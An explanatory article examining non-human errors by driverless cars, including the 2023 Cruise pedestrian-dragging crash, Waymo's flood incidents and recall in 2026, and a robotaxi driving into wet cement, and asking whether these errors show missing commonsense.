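# Driverless-car errors that no human would make, and whether they show missing commonsense

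## How driverless cars decide, and the argument from their strange errors

On April 20, 2026, floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, swept an empty driverless taxi into a creek (Navarro and Clayton, *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio*, 2026). The car had detected that the water might be impassable but had driven on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

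The car belonged to Waymo, the leading robotaxi operator in the United States, owned by Google's parent company. A robotaxi carries paying passengers with no driver. Its automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving, with no person in the car ready to take over. In February 2026 Waymo had 3,000 vehicles, which gave over 400,000 rides a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the US. Manufacturers file Part 573 reports with it to describe a safety defect, its history and its remedy.

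Waymo's cars have few serious crashes for the distance they cover. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a more than tenfold reduction compared with human drivers. Some of the cars' errors still look bizarre, and several researchers have concluded from errors like these that driverless cars do not understand what is happening around them. Whether that follows depends a good deal on how the cars turn sensor data into driving decisions.

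### A double-parked van, from sensor to steering

Suppose a delivery van is stopped in the only lane on its side of a two-way city street, with its hazard lights flashing, while the driver carries boxes into a shop. A robotaxi comes up behind the van.

Three kinds of sensor detect the van. Lidar sends out millions of laser pulses and times their return, which gives the van's shape and distance in three dimensions. Cameras (29 of them on the Jaguars in Waymo's fleet) add colour, including the orange of the hazard lights, and writing. Radar measures distance and speed, and works in rain, fog and snow. Waymo (2026) explains that its newest set of sensors overlaps by design, so that lidar and radar fill in where something limits a camera's view.

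The robotaxi also carries a detailed street map showing lane markings, curbs, stop signs and crosswalks. Software matches live sensor data against the map to locate the car, since GPS signals can fade. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as a "prior", a starting assumption that the sensor data can update. In the van's case, the map shows that this is a driving lane, not a row of parking spaces, and that the next traffic light is a long way off. The mapping drives also turn up local oddities that engineers can use in training. In the Fashion District of Los Angeles, Waymo (2020) came across hundreds of shop mannequins on the street that software might mistake for pedestrians about to cross.

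After that the software has three tasks: perception (finding what is around the car), prediction (guessing how it will move) and planning (choosing a path). Amazon Science describes how these work at Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company. Perception picks out each vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian, assigns it a class, and tracks its speed and direction. The software then draws the scene from above, with the robotaxi in the centre and about 60 layers of information. One layer might mark a pedestrian with a 1 if they are holding a phone and a 0 if not, because people with phones tend to behave differently. In a design like this, prediction can't use a fact about the street that no layer records. It receives the van as a stationary box, perhaps with a mark for its hazard lights.

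The prediction step uses the picture to estimate where each thing that might move will go. A neural network (a program that learns from examples) assigns probabilities to possible paths up to about eight seconds ahead and recalculates them every tenth of a second. Nobody has to label the training examples by hand, because the recordings show where everything went next. The network should assign nearly all the probability to the van staying where it is.

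That forecast does not settle what to do, because a car waiting in a queue will probably also stand still for the next eight seconds, and swerving round a queue is bad driving. The software needs to tell a parked vehicle from a waiting one. *Autonomous Vehicle Movement Around Stationary Vehicles* (Warshauer-Baker and Weinstein-Raun, 2018), a patent application assigned to General Motors, proposed rules for this. The vehicle ahead counts as double-parked if its hazard lights are on or if nearby traffic is moving faster than a set speed, but not if it is at a red light, at a stop sign or behind another vehicle. The time since it last moved is a further cue. These rules capture a fair amount of what a driver knows about parked vans, without mentioning couriers or boxes, but they have odd gaps. Read literally, they would keep the robotaxi waiting behind two double-parked vans, because the rear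 van is standing behind another vehicle.

Planning then compares the paths on offer. In the textbook version, the planner gives every candidate path a cost and takes the cheapest:

cost = (w₁ × collision risk) + (w₂ × rule-breaking) + (w₃ × discomfort) + (w₄ × delay)

The weights w₁ to w₄ set how much each item counts. Suppose, with invented figures, that crossing the centre line adds a penalty of 30 and each second of waiting adds 1. Waiting is then better if the van will leave in ten seconds, but going round is better if it will stay for two minutes, provided no oncoming car raises the collision risk. The right choice therefore depends on how long the van will stay, which a human driver judges from the open back doors and the pile of boxes.

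Waymo's current software learns much of this trade-off from experience. In simulation, the driving network receives rewards and penalties for its actions, and a separate model, the Critic, assesses its driving for safety, compliance with traffic law and smoothness. On the road, a validation layer acts as a backstop, checking every path the network proposes against physical limits and traffic law.

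The three tasks no longer correspond to three separate programs. Waymo describes a network with a fast part, which combines sensor data into objects, and a slow part, a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) that draws on Google's Gemini for knowledge of the world. A decoder takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path. Waymo gives the example of a vehicle on fire. The lanes beside it may be clear, so geometry alone would permit driving past, but the vision-language model can send a signal that prompts the car to take another route or turn around. Waymo says this model is too slow to control the car from moment to moment.

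Tesla, Wayve and Waabi have gone further and are developing "end-to-end" networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). The article also reports Waymo's view that a purely end-to-end system does not meet its safety bar. The difference is probably smaller than either side suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo also trains its whole network end to end, and that Wayve's design includes a separate safety sub-system. But because Waymo keeps distinct parts, its engineers can compare the list of detected objects with what was really on the street, and then examine the chosen path separately. This helps anyone studying errors distinguish a car that never detected the water from one that detected it and drove on.

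Waymo's cars have changed how they behave around double-parked vehicles. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), a San Francisco rider recalls sitting in a Waymo for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. By late 2025, the same rider found that Waymos would go around. A passenger can't tell whether the software now represents more about parked cars or just waits less time before passing them.

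### When no path will do

Sometimes every option looks bad, as when the oncoming traffic never lets up or the van's load juts into the gap. When an ADS detects a situation it cannot handle, a crash or a fault, it takes a scripted action called a fallback maneuver, such as pulling over or stopping in lane. The goal is a minimal risk condition, which is a stopped or otherwise stable state. Waymo's cars carry a second computer that runs in the background and brings the car to a safe stop if the main one fails. Missy Cummings, an engineer and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, warns in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that a car that stops whenever it cannot resolve its uncertainty may block a street for hours, holding up ambulances and fire engines.

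The software can also request remote assistance from a person, who can answer a question or suggest a path but does not steer the vehicle directly. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an unusual arrangement of cones. A staff member looks at the live camera feeds and a three-dimensional image of what the software has detected, then confirms which lane the cones are meant to close. In the hardest cases, the staff member proposes a path. For the van, the staff member might only need to confirm that it is parked.

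The ADS may use or reject this advice, and it keeps control throughout. After a power cut left Waymos stranded in San Francisco, Stanford CIS, a law school research centre, raised the possibility that the cars would have rejected anything the remote staff could have suggested.

A driverless system may drive only within its operational design domain, which specifies the permitted roads, weather, speeds and times. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) recalls in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors later closed, used to suspend its San Francisco service at any hint of fog. A company can deal with a hard situation by improving how the software handles it or by keeping the cars away from it. Waymo's interim remedy after San Antonio was to keep its cars off fast roads at times and places with a raised risk of flooding.

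### Commonsense, and errors that people do not make

AI researchers have never settled on a definition of commonsense. Marcus and Davis, in *AI's hardest problem*, describe it as the basic knowledge that we expect ordinary people to have, such as that people don't like losing their money. For driving, it is useful to define it slightly more fully, as everyday knowledge of how objects, substances and people behave, applied to situations never met before. By that definition, a car doesn't show commonsense if it goes round a van just because its training data included a thousand similar vans, and nor does a person who has just memorised a rule about hazard lights.

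The standard survey, *Commonsense Reasoning and Commonsense Knowledge in Artificial Intelligence* (2015), by the computer scientist Ernest Davis and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, lists time, space, physical interactions and people among the subjects of commonsense reasoning. The commonsense used on the road is of roughly three kinds.

*Physical* commonsense concerns objects and substances. In an example from Davis and Marcus, a pin stuck into a carrot leaves a hole in the carrot but not in the pin, while a hole made in water fills at once. A driver who knows that a smooth brown surface may hide deep water uses this kind of knowledge.

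*Causal* commonsense concerns what an action or event will bring about. Davis and Marcus report real progress for cases where events happen one at a time with certain outcomes, there is a single actor, and the reasoner knows everything relevant. A city street meets none of these strict conditions. Davis and Marcus add that much is known about relaxing them, but that linking actions at different scales was still unsolved when they wrote. Their example is a person cooking one evening, who is at once meeting a partner's parents, making dinner for four and cutting a zucchini.

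*Social* commonsense concerns what people want, believe and intend. We use it to infer that a courier who walks back to the van with an empty trolley is probably coming for more boxes. We also use it to recognise a police officer's raised palm as an instruction, unlike a friend's wave from the pavement.

Davis and Marcus also explain why a large store of examples may not be enough. In many domains, a few cases are very frequent and a vast number of others are each rare. On the road, these rare situations, known as the long tail, are common when taken together. A system that learns the frequent cases improves quickly at first, then more and more slowly. In their example, a robot waiter should not serve wine in a glass with a dead cockroach at the bottom, but hardly any text mentions this, and the robot will hardly ever need to know it.

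A *non-human error* is an error that a sober, attentive, licensed driver would almost never make in the same situation, meaning on the same road and in the same light, weather and speed. An error can still count as non-human if drunk or distracted people make it. "Almost never" is a claim about frequency, so in principle it can be checked against what drivers do. The definition covers only the behaviour and not its cause, which the argument from strange errors is meant to explain.

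### The argument

1. The vehicle made error E.
2. A sober, attentive, licensed driver would almost never make E in the same situation.
3. The best explanation of this difference is that the driver has commonsense knowledge that the vehicle lacks.
4. Therefore the vehicle lacks that knowledge.

Philosophers call this form of reasoning inference to the best explanation. A doctor uses it to diagnose measles from a rash, and the diagnosis is only as good as the doctor's reasons for ruling out other causes. The argument from strange errors also moves from performance, what a system does on one occasion, to competence, the knowledge or ability it has.

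Brooks gives the clearest recent example. In November 2025 a large FedEx truck was parked facing uphill outside Brooks's house, on a steep, narrow San Francisco street. A nine-foot load on its lift gate stuck out past the side of the truck. An empty Waymo came down the hill and began to squeeze past, and Brooks walked straight at it until it backed off. It tried again within a minute, and then a third time, before turning and leaving uphill. Brooks infers that a remote staff member helped it. "Any human driver", Brooks writes, would have seen that the truck was never going to reverse down the hill, and would have turned around.

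Cummings argued more broadly in 2023 that the AI in cars cannot "understand" a situation or its context, and that incidents such as robotaxis driving through active firefighting scenes show that it lacks judgment under uncertainty. In a 2015 survey, Marcus and Davis argued that any robot working in an uncontrolled setting needs commonsense to respond properly to events that nobody anticipated. The survey appeared well before anyone used a vision-language model in a taxi.

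Four questions bring the argument down to particular cases.

1. **What did the vehicle detect?** If perception missed the object altogether, the trouble may have begun before any knowledge of how that object behaves could help. The line is not perfectly clean, because people recognise half-hidden objects partly by knowing what belongs in a scene, as Davis and Marcus observe of the chairs and taps in a photograph of a kitchen.
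2. **What did its software make it do?** The behaviour may have come from a learned preference, a hand-written rule, a fallback maneuver or a remote worker's answer.
3. **What knowledge would have prevented the error?** It should be possible to put this in a plain sentence. For Brooks's truck the sentence might be that a truck facing uphill on a narrow street will leave uphill, once the driver has dealt with the load.
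4. **What did the fix change?** Engineers may have added training examples, altered a threshold or a rule, or redrawn the area in which the cars drive, and a car can stop making an error without having gained the knowledge that a human driver would have used to avoid it.

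## The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in 2023

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise was a subsidiary of General Motors and Waymo's main rival in the city at the time.

After the crash, Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to look for the technical cause and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine what Cruise had told regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports together that January. Exponent inspected the car, went through its recorded data frame by frame and questioned Cruise's staff, so the evidence of what the vehicle detected is unusually good. But it is not neutral. Stanford CIS describes Exponent as "known for working with defendants", and Cruise heavily redacted the analysis it released. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi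 Crash*, by the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024), advises readers to assume that both reports show Cruise in the best possible light. Admissions in the reports therefore deserve more weight than excuses for Cruise's conduct.

### Seventeen seconds at Fifth and Market

The robotaxi, an electric hatchback that Cruise had named Panini, was empty. It was waiting at a red light on the north side of Market Street, in the right of two lanes, with a human-driven Nissan Sentra on its left. The ADS had already detected a pedestrian on the pavement, classified her correctly and begun to track her. When the light turned green, both cars started across the intersection, and the pedestrian stepped into the crosswalk on the far side against a "Do Not Walk" signal.

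The times below are in seconds from the moment the robotaxi hit her. The figures are Exponent's, except for the first two speeds, which Koopman read from Exponent's graphs.

| Time | What happened | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian entered the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She left the robotaxi's lane for the Nissan's | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She paused in the Nissan's lane, facing oncoming traffic | 15.0 mph |
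| −2.9 | The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −1.17 | She came off the Nissan | 17.9 mph |
| −0.78 | She landed face down in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The ADS sent braking and steering commands | 19.1 mph |
| 0 | The robotaxi's front bumper hit her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her | braking |
| 1.78 | It stopped | 0 |
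| 1.83 | It set off again, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggered a stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | It came to rest, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

Perception worked well until the Nissan hit the pedestrian, but prediction had already gone wrong. The ADS correctly forecast that she would be out of its lane in time, and it accelerated on that basis. Then, 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi's own impact and almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, its predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan became consistent with a collision between the two. The software compared each path with the robotaxi's planned route and found no conflict, but it did not check whether the Nissan and the pedestrian might hit each other.

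After the Nissan hit her, she spent about 1.7 seconds on it, first on its hood and then tumbling to its roof, and the ADS classified her correctly only some of the time. It last did so 0.3 seconds before the robotaxi reached her. By then it was reacting to a patch of "occupied space" in its lane. Cruise had designed the software to presume that such an object might be a person, so it braked hard. But it issued the command about half a second after she landed, too late to reduce the speed at impact by more than 0.5 mph.

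### Whether a person could have avoided the first impact

Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It allows a driver 2 to 3 seconds to notice and react to an unexpected hazard at night, then 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop. Only 2.9 seconds passed between the Nissan's impact and the robotaxi's.

Adding the two times together and comparing the total with 2.9 seconds is too strict, because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance than a car that keeps its speed. Exponent also calculated that the robotaxi would have missed her if the ADS had requested braking 0.78 seconds before impact. With similar brakes, a driver who saw the Nissan hit her would have had about 2.1 seconds (2.9 minus 0.78) to react, which is just inside Exponent's range. A driver who had noticed her stranded in the next lane and expected trouble would have had time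 to spare, since Exponent puts reactions to expected hazards at 1.1 to 1.6 seconds. Other drivers would not have seen the Nissan hit her at all, because of glare or the pillar beside the windscreen.

By the same arithmetic, a computer should have been able to avoid the collision in the 2.1 seconds available, yet Exponent found that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan's impact. Koopman complains that Exponent keeps changing its standard of comparison. Exponent treats the robotaxi as a machine that can trust its own forecasts when it accelerates toward a person in a crosswalk, but when it fails to brake in time, Exponent compares it with an ordinary driver who could not have reacted so fast.

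Koopman also points to California's traffic code, which requires drivers to slow down as they approach a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The robotaxi more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was in its lane. If it had slowed, it would have had more room when she came back into its lane. The Nissan's driver also sped up, hit her without braking, and fled.

A careful driver might well have avoided the pedestrian, but many sober, attentive drivers would have hit her, so the first impact does not count as an error that no human would make.

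### Why the car drove on

The dragging counts as an error that no attentive human driver would make. Exponent conceded that an alert and attentive driver would have noticed an impact of some sort and would not have driven on without investigating. Hit-and-run drivers have also dragged victims, but Cruise was not aiming for the standard of a driver who flees.

Exponent found no sensor or computer failure, and no software fault, that could have contributed. The car behaved as designed, given the information it had. After a crash, a collision detection subsystem chose the fallback maneuver using inputs such as the type of object, the part of the car hit, and the estimated severity. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stop in place, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). A frontal collision with a person called for an emergency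 stop, while a side collision counted as less severe and led to an "outermost lane stop", in which the car moves to the edge of the road.

The subsystem used the object's most recent track to work out where the impact had been. Just before the robotaxi hit her, the pedestrian was so close and so low that the lidar sensors feeding this subsystem detected only one raised leg, bent out toward the next lane. The resulting track placed her beside the car rather than in front of it, so the ADS recorded a side impact and chose the milder response.

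A second error was in Cruise's map, which had the wrong label on the edge of the outermost lane. The robotaxi was already in that lane and did not need to move, but because of the label, the ADS rejected the spot as a place to stop. The car moved off after being still for 0.05 seconds.

Pulling over is a sensible default after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard to the traffic behind it. Cruise had an additional reason to clear the lane, since its cars had drawn months of complaints for blocking streets and emergency crews. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design.

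Pulling over after a crash is safe only if nobody is in the way, including under the car. Cruise's designers relied on the crash category to judge this. If the category was "side impact", the system assumed the person was beside the car and let it move, without separately checking where the person actually was. Koopman proposes that a car should not move after a collision until it has established the position of every vulnerable road user, including any underneath it. If it can't, it should wait for remote assistance. Cruise's remote staff connected within about five seconds, but by then the car was already dragging the pedestrian.

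The term "minimal risk condition" may encourage this kind of mistake. It suggests that the risk is as low as possible, but Koopman notes that the industry standard behind the term does not require this. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) makes the related argument that a vehicle moving without analysing its surroundings may still reach a minimal risk condition, but that any other maneuver may also lead to one.

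The pedestrian's body eventually caused the car to stop. At 3.8 seconds, her resistance to the car's motion triggered the traction control. By 5.8 seconds, the left rear wheel had turned by a noticeably different amount from the other three. The ADS, which never identified a person under the car, treated this as a loss of driving capability, entered what Cruise calls a "degraded state", and stopped the car three seconds later. This fallback maneuver for malfunctions interrupted the one for crashes, which could otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

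### Lost tracking, a wrong category or missing knowledge

There are three plausible explanations of the dragging, and each suggests a different repair.

- **Lost tracking.** The software no longer had the pedestrian's position. Engineers could add sensors, or write a tracker that can follow a person through a collision.
- **A wrong crash category.** The rule for frontal collisions was sound, but a bad input meant that it never ran. Engineers could make the category more reliable.
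- **Missing general knowledge.** The software had nothing equivalent to the knowledge that someone who has just been hit, and is now out of sight, may be under the car. This one is harder to repair, at least in general.

Exponent names the car's miscategorization of the collision as the root cause of the second movement. The case for this is strong, because an emergency stop would have kept the car where it was. The error occurred because the car had lost track of the pedestrian's position. It had also lost her classification as a pedestrian, but this made no difference after the crash, since the subsystem handled unknown objects and pedestrians in the same way.

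A side camera had the pedestrian's feet and lower legs in view throughout. The ADS detected the legs briefly but did not classify or track them. Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, infers that Cruise had not trained it on images of legs sticking out from under the car. More sensing might have helped, but robotaxis have no sensors underneath because dirt would quickly disable them, according to industry experts cited by Mission Local (2025), a San Francisco news site.

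Lost tracking and the wrong category don't explain why the car kept going for seven seconds after it set off again. By then the front wheel had gone over something, the camera was recording a pair of legs, and the wheels were working against a resistance. Each of these was a reason to doubt that the car had merely knocked something with its side. A driver who had just watched the Nissan throw a person into the road would have connected these signs at once. The software held them as separate items: a track that had ended, a patch of occupied space, a side impact, an unclassified detection and a problem with the wheels. Nothing in the published analysis suggests that any part of the ADS combined them. The car kept no working belief that a person was underneath, in the sense that once the track ended, the software had no record of a hidden person for later evidence to confirm.

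Missy Cummings, the former NHTSA adviser, calls the missing ability "object permanence", the understanding that a thing still exists when it is out of view. She was commenting on the death of KitKat, a shop cat that a Waymo ran over in San Francisco in October 2025. Surveillance video described by Mission Local (2025) shows the cat under the stopped car for about 25 seconds before the car drove off. A woman had been crouching by the front wheel, trying to get the cat out. Cummings says autonomous vehicles forget whatever goes beneath them because they have no memory. Taken literally, that is too strong, because Cruise's software had followed the pedestrian under one track number for about 35 seconds before the Nissan hit her. It lacked a memory of her that could last after the sensors stopped detecting her.

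Zoox's robotaxis had a similar weakness. In May 2025, an e-scooter rider ran into a stationary, empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell next to it. The robotaxi then started to move, but did not touch the rider. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) attributes this to a defect in which a car that is stopped, or moving at less than 0.5 metres per second, may fail to detect a person lying right beside it. Zoox's cars have a separate system that detects impacts and alerts remote staff, but the San Francisco car still began to move. Zoox recalled the software on 270 vehicles. The Cruise case alone could have been a mistake in one company's code, but a second case makes it more likely that designers tend to overlook people on the ground.

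On balance, putting the crash in the wrong category best explains why the Cruise car pulled over, and the missing general knowledge best explains why nothing made it stop once it had started. This gives the argument from strange errors some support, but not quite the support it needs, because the relevant knowledge was partly there. Cruise's engineers evidently knew that a car should stay put after hitting a person head-on, and had written this into the software for one category of crash. A blunter rule, such as never moving after hitting a possible person until a human has looked, would have prevented the dragging without giving the car any more understanding.

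Such a rule helps only if somebody thinks to write it, whereas a driver with commonsense does not need to have foreseen the situation. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called the scenario "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical" even while analysing the crash that had just happened. Koopman replies that a car throwing a pedestrian into another lane is quite foreseeable.

### The recall

In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 driverless systems to update the collision detection subsystem. Cruise said that with the update, the robotaxi would have stayed still on October 2. It described the defect narrowly, saying it could arise after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. Cruise did not explain in the filing whether the new software located such a pedestrian more accurately or just kept the car stopped after more kinds of crash. Either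 change could have prevented the dragging, and neither requires the car to represent a person hidden underneath it. The recall did not cover the prediction software, which had failed to foresee the Nissan's collision.

Sources disagree about whether the pedestrian was lying on the ground when the robotaxi reached her. Exponent says she was face down in the lane. But according to interview notes in Quinn Emanuel's report, one of Cruise's remote workers recalled seeing her flung onto the robotaxi's hood, and Koopman accepts that she was at least partly on it. If they are right, Cruise's description of the defect leaves out part of the crash that prompted the recall.

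Cruise estimated in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted for the same recall, that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven a little over five million miles at the time of the crash, and Waymo has since driven more than 200 million. At Cruise's estimated rate, a fleet would have between two and twenty such collisions over that distance, so a company that plans to grow cannot treat them as too rare to matter.

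### What Cruise told regulators

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. The company met regulators and city officials that day, intending to play the full 45-second video and let it "speak for itself". In most of the meetings nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging, and in three of them a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly. Journalists saw a version that ended before the dragging. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA.

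On October 24, 2023, the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise's later summary, one of the department's stated reasons was that the company had not disclosed that the car pulled forward and dragged the pedestrian. Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days later. Its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24% of its workforce.

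Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" mentality toward regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead them. But Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000 to resolve the criminal charge, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. NHTSA imposed a separate civil penalty of $1.5 million, and California's utilities commission fined the company $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. Koopman notes that the pedestrian's settlement was reportedly between $8 million and $12 million.

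General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, and Cruise's driverless taxi service never returned.

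## Flooded roads, wet cement and utility poles

The Cruise car dragged a pedestrian after its software lost track of her. In San Antonio on April 20, 2026, Waymo's software detected the hazard, but the car drove into it anyway. Better sensors would not obviously have helped, so the Waymo case is closer to what critics mean by missing commonsense.

### The San Antonio flood

The car was travelling empty on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. Two flash flood warnings were in effect in the area that day, according to Fox Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars*. Waymo's recall report to NHTSA does not mention that the car ended up in Salado Creek, which Navarro and Clayton reported, or that another empty robotaxi had become stranded in floodwater elsewhere in the city about two weeks earlier. *Waymo set to return to San Antonio after flood incidents paused service* (Clayton,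 2026) describes both events.

According to Waymo, the defect is that on higher-speed roads the car may slow but not stop when it detects a "potentially untraversable flooded lane". In this description, the car detects the possible hazard but makes the wrong decision. The wording also suggests that the software already had some knowledge of water, because a system can only apply that label, even tentatively, if it has some link between how a surface looks and what will happen to a car that enters it.

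The recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, and Waymo left it blank. Any explanation of the decision is therefore inference, but a planner that weighs costs could easily produce it. Let *p* be the probability that the water is impassable, *L* the loss if the car enters impassable water, and *S* the cost of stopping in the lane. The planner drives on when

*p* × *L* < *S*

Suppose, with invented figures, that *p* is 0.1 and *L* is 200, so the expected loss from entering the water is 20. On a quiet street, the expected loss from stopping might be 10, so the car stops. On a 40 mph road, where the car behind may run into a stopped vehicle, that loss might be 30, so the car drives into the water, even though the water and the detection are the same. This would explain why Waymo describes the defect as limited to higher-speed roads.

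It would also explain why the car slowed. Slowing down reduces the harm from most things on a road surface, including potholes and the shallow standing water that makes tyres lose grip. If the planner calculated that slowing would halve *L*, the expected cost of going on would fall to 10, and creeping forward would look like a good compromise. But water deep enough to float a car will float it at 10 mph as well as at 40.

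On this account, any of the three numbers could have been wrong. If *p* was too low, the software misjudged this particular flood. If *L* was too low, it underestimated what floods do to cars. If *S* was too high, the mistake was about traffic, and the car could have driven in even if its estimates about water were right. Waymo has admitted to a broadly similar mistake on freeways, where its cars could enter construction zones because they were "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

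The software may also have followed a simple rule, such as slowing for a possible flood and stopping only for a definite one. Late detection is less likely, because Waymo says that the car proceeded, not that it was unable to stop in time. A car braking from 40 mph at four metres per second squared, a moderate rate for a wet road, needs about 40 metres to stop, so it would have entered the water if it had detected it only 20 metres away. Waymo does not mention whether the car asked for remote assistance.

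### Keeping the cars away from water

Waymo applied its interim remedy to all 3,791 affected vehicles on the day of the accident. It used weather-related controls and map changes to narrow their operational design domain, the conditions in which they are designed to drive. Keeping a car off low-lying roads during a storm means it doesn't have to handle flooding there.

The remedy moved the judgment about water from the car, which could observe it, to people and programs that had only a weather forecast and a map. The filing does not indicate that Waymo changed what a car does when it meets a flood. If the forecast was wrong, or the water did not come from rain, a car could still reach a flooded road with the same software as before.

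NHTSA did not accept this as a complete repair. Its letter of May 11, 2026, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway*, is headed "Remedy Not Supplied" and requires Waymo to describe the final remedy in an amended report. No amended report had been found by early December 2026, so it is unclear whether Waymo has filed one.

The interim remedy failed within a month. On May 20, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo drove along a flooded street and was stuck for about an hour. Waymo said that streets flooded before the National Weather Service had issued any warning, watch or advisory (O'Kane, 2026, *Waymo pauses Atlanta service as its robotaxis keep driving into floods*). Waymo's internal triggers had not taken effect either, according to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps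 driverless car*.

A passenger's account from the same afternoon gives more detail about how the cars behaved. Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for the Atlanta newspaper AJC (2026), spent two and a half hours on what should have been a 20-minute ride. Her Waymo got stuck three times:

- It tried to pull over for safety and chose a flooded church car park. Knudsen said a customer service agent had to reverse it out manually, although Waymo maintains that its remote staff only suggest paths.
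- About 15 minutes later it drove into a flooded road at normal speed, jerked, and stood in the water for five to ten minutes before getting out by itself.
- Under a bridge, other cars were getting through easily in the left lane. The Waymo took the right lane, where the water was deeper, and an agent again had to reverse it.

The first of these resembles the Cruise dragging, because a maneuver meant to make the car safe took it somewhere worse. The second differs from the San Antonio case because the car kept its normal speed, so it may not have detected the water at all. The third is the most telling because Knudsen could judge the depth by watching the cars ahead, without any special view of the water. The robotaxi's sensors track surrounding vehicles very well, so its software probably had the same evidence but did not use it to assess the water.

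AJC also asked Waymo how a car would respond to a flood not caused by weather, such as a burst water main. Waymo did not answer. The question matters because an interim remedy that depends on weather alerts cannot help with such a flood.

Waymo suspended service in five cities, according to TTNews' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, or six, according to Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026). Waymo said that only one Atlanta car had needed recovery. Service in Atlanta resumed after a week (AJC, 2026).

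### San Francisco, November 2026

On the morning of November 18, 2026, heavy rain flooded two lanes of Oak Street in San Francisco, and water spouted from the manholes. A Waymo stopped in front of the water and stayed there. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a bystander who filmed the car complained that it was blocking the shallowest of the flooded lanes. Across town, a passenger had been in another Waymo for an hour and a half. The passenger said the car had pulled over more than ten times and that they could no longer reach customer support.

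Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet before it suspended service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents (*Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, 2026). Five days later it stopped service again, before the rain arrived. The forecast combined heavy rain with king tides, which are unusually high tides (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). The second pause had no announced end date (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

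The car on Oak Street stopped at water that other drivers were crossing, the opposite of the mistake in San Antonio, where the car entered impassable water. The recall concerned only faster roads, and the cars may always have stopped for water on ordinary city streets, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that Waymo made its software more cautious between the two incidents.

Either way, the two mistakes are connected, because a planner that estimates depth poorly can enter fewer floods only by stopping more readily, which makes it block more passable streets. Reducing both errors requires judging the water better, which a driver with commonsense is supposed to be able to do. Human drivers do not always manage it. At about the time the Waymo was blocking Oak Street, firefighters were rescuing two people from cars stuck in floodwater a few miles away.

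### The car in wet cement

On August 15, 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi drove into a construction site on Golden Gate Avenue in San Francisco and sank its front wheels into fresh concrete. Business Insider's *A driverless car in San Francisco drove right into wet concrete* (2023) quotes a resident, Paul Harvey, as saying the car thought the concrete was a road because it "ain't got a brain". The city had to repave that part of the street at Cruise's expense.

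A human driver would hardly have needed to identify the concrete, which is the focus of Harvey's explanation. A spokeswoman for the city's public works department told Autoblog (2023) that workers had closed off the section with cones and stood at either end with flags. A driver who had never heard of concrete would have stopped, because flags and cones show that somebody wants traffic to stop, whatever lies beyond them. The car therefore missed both the concrete and a more obvious, social reason to stay out.

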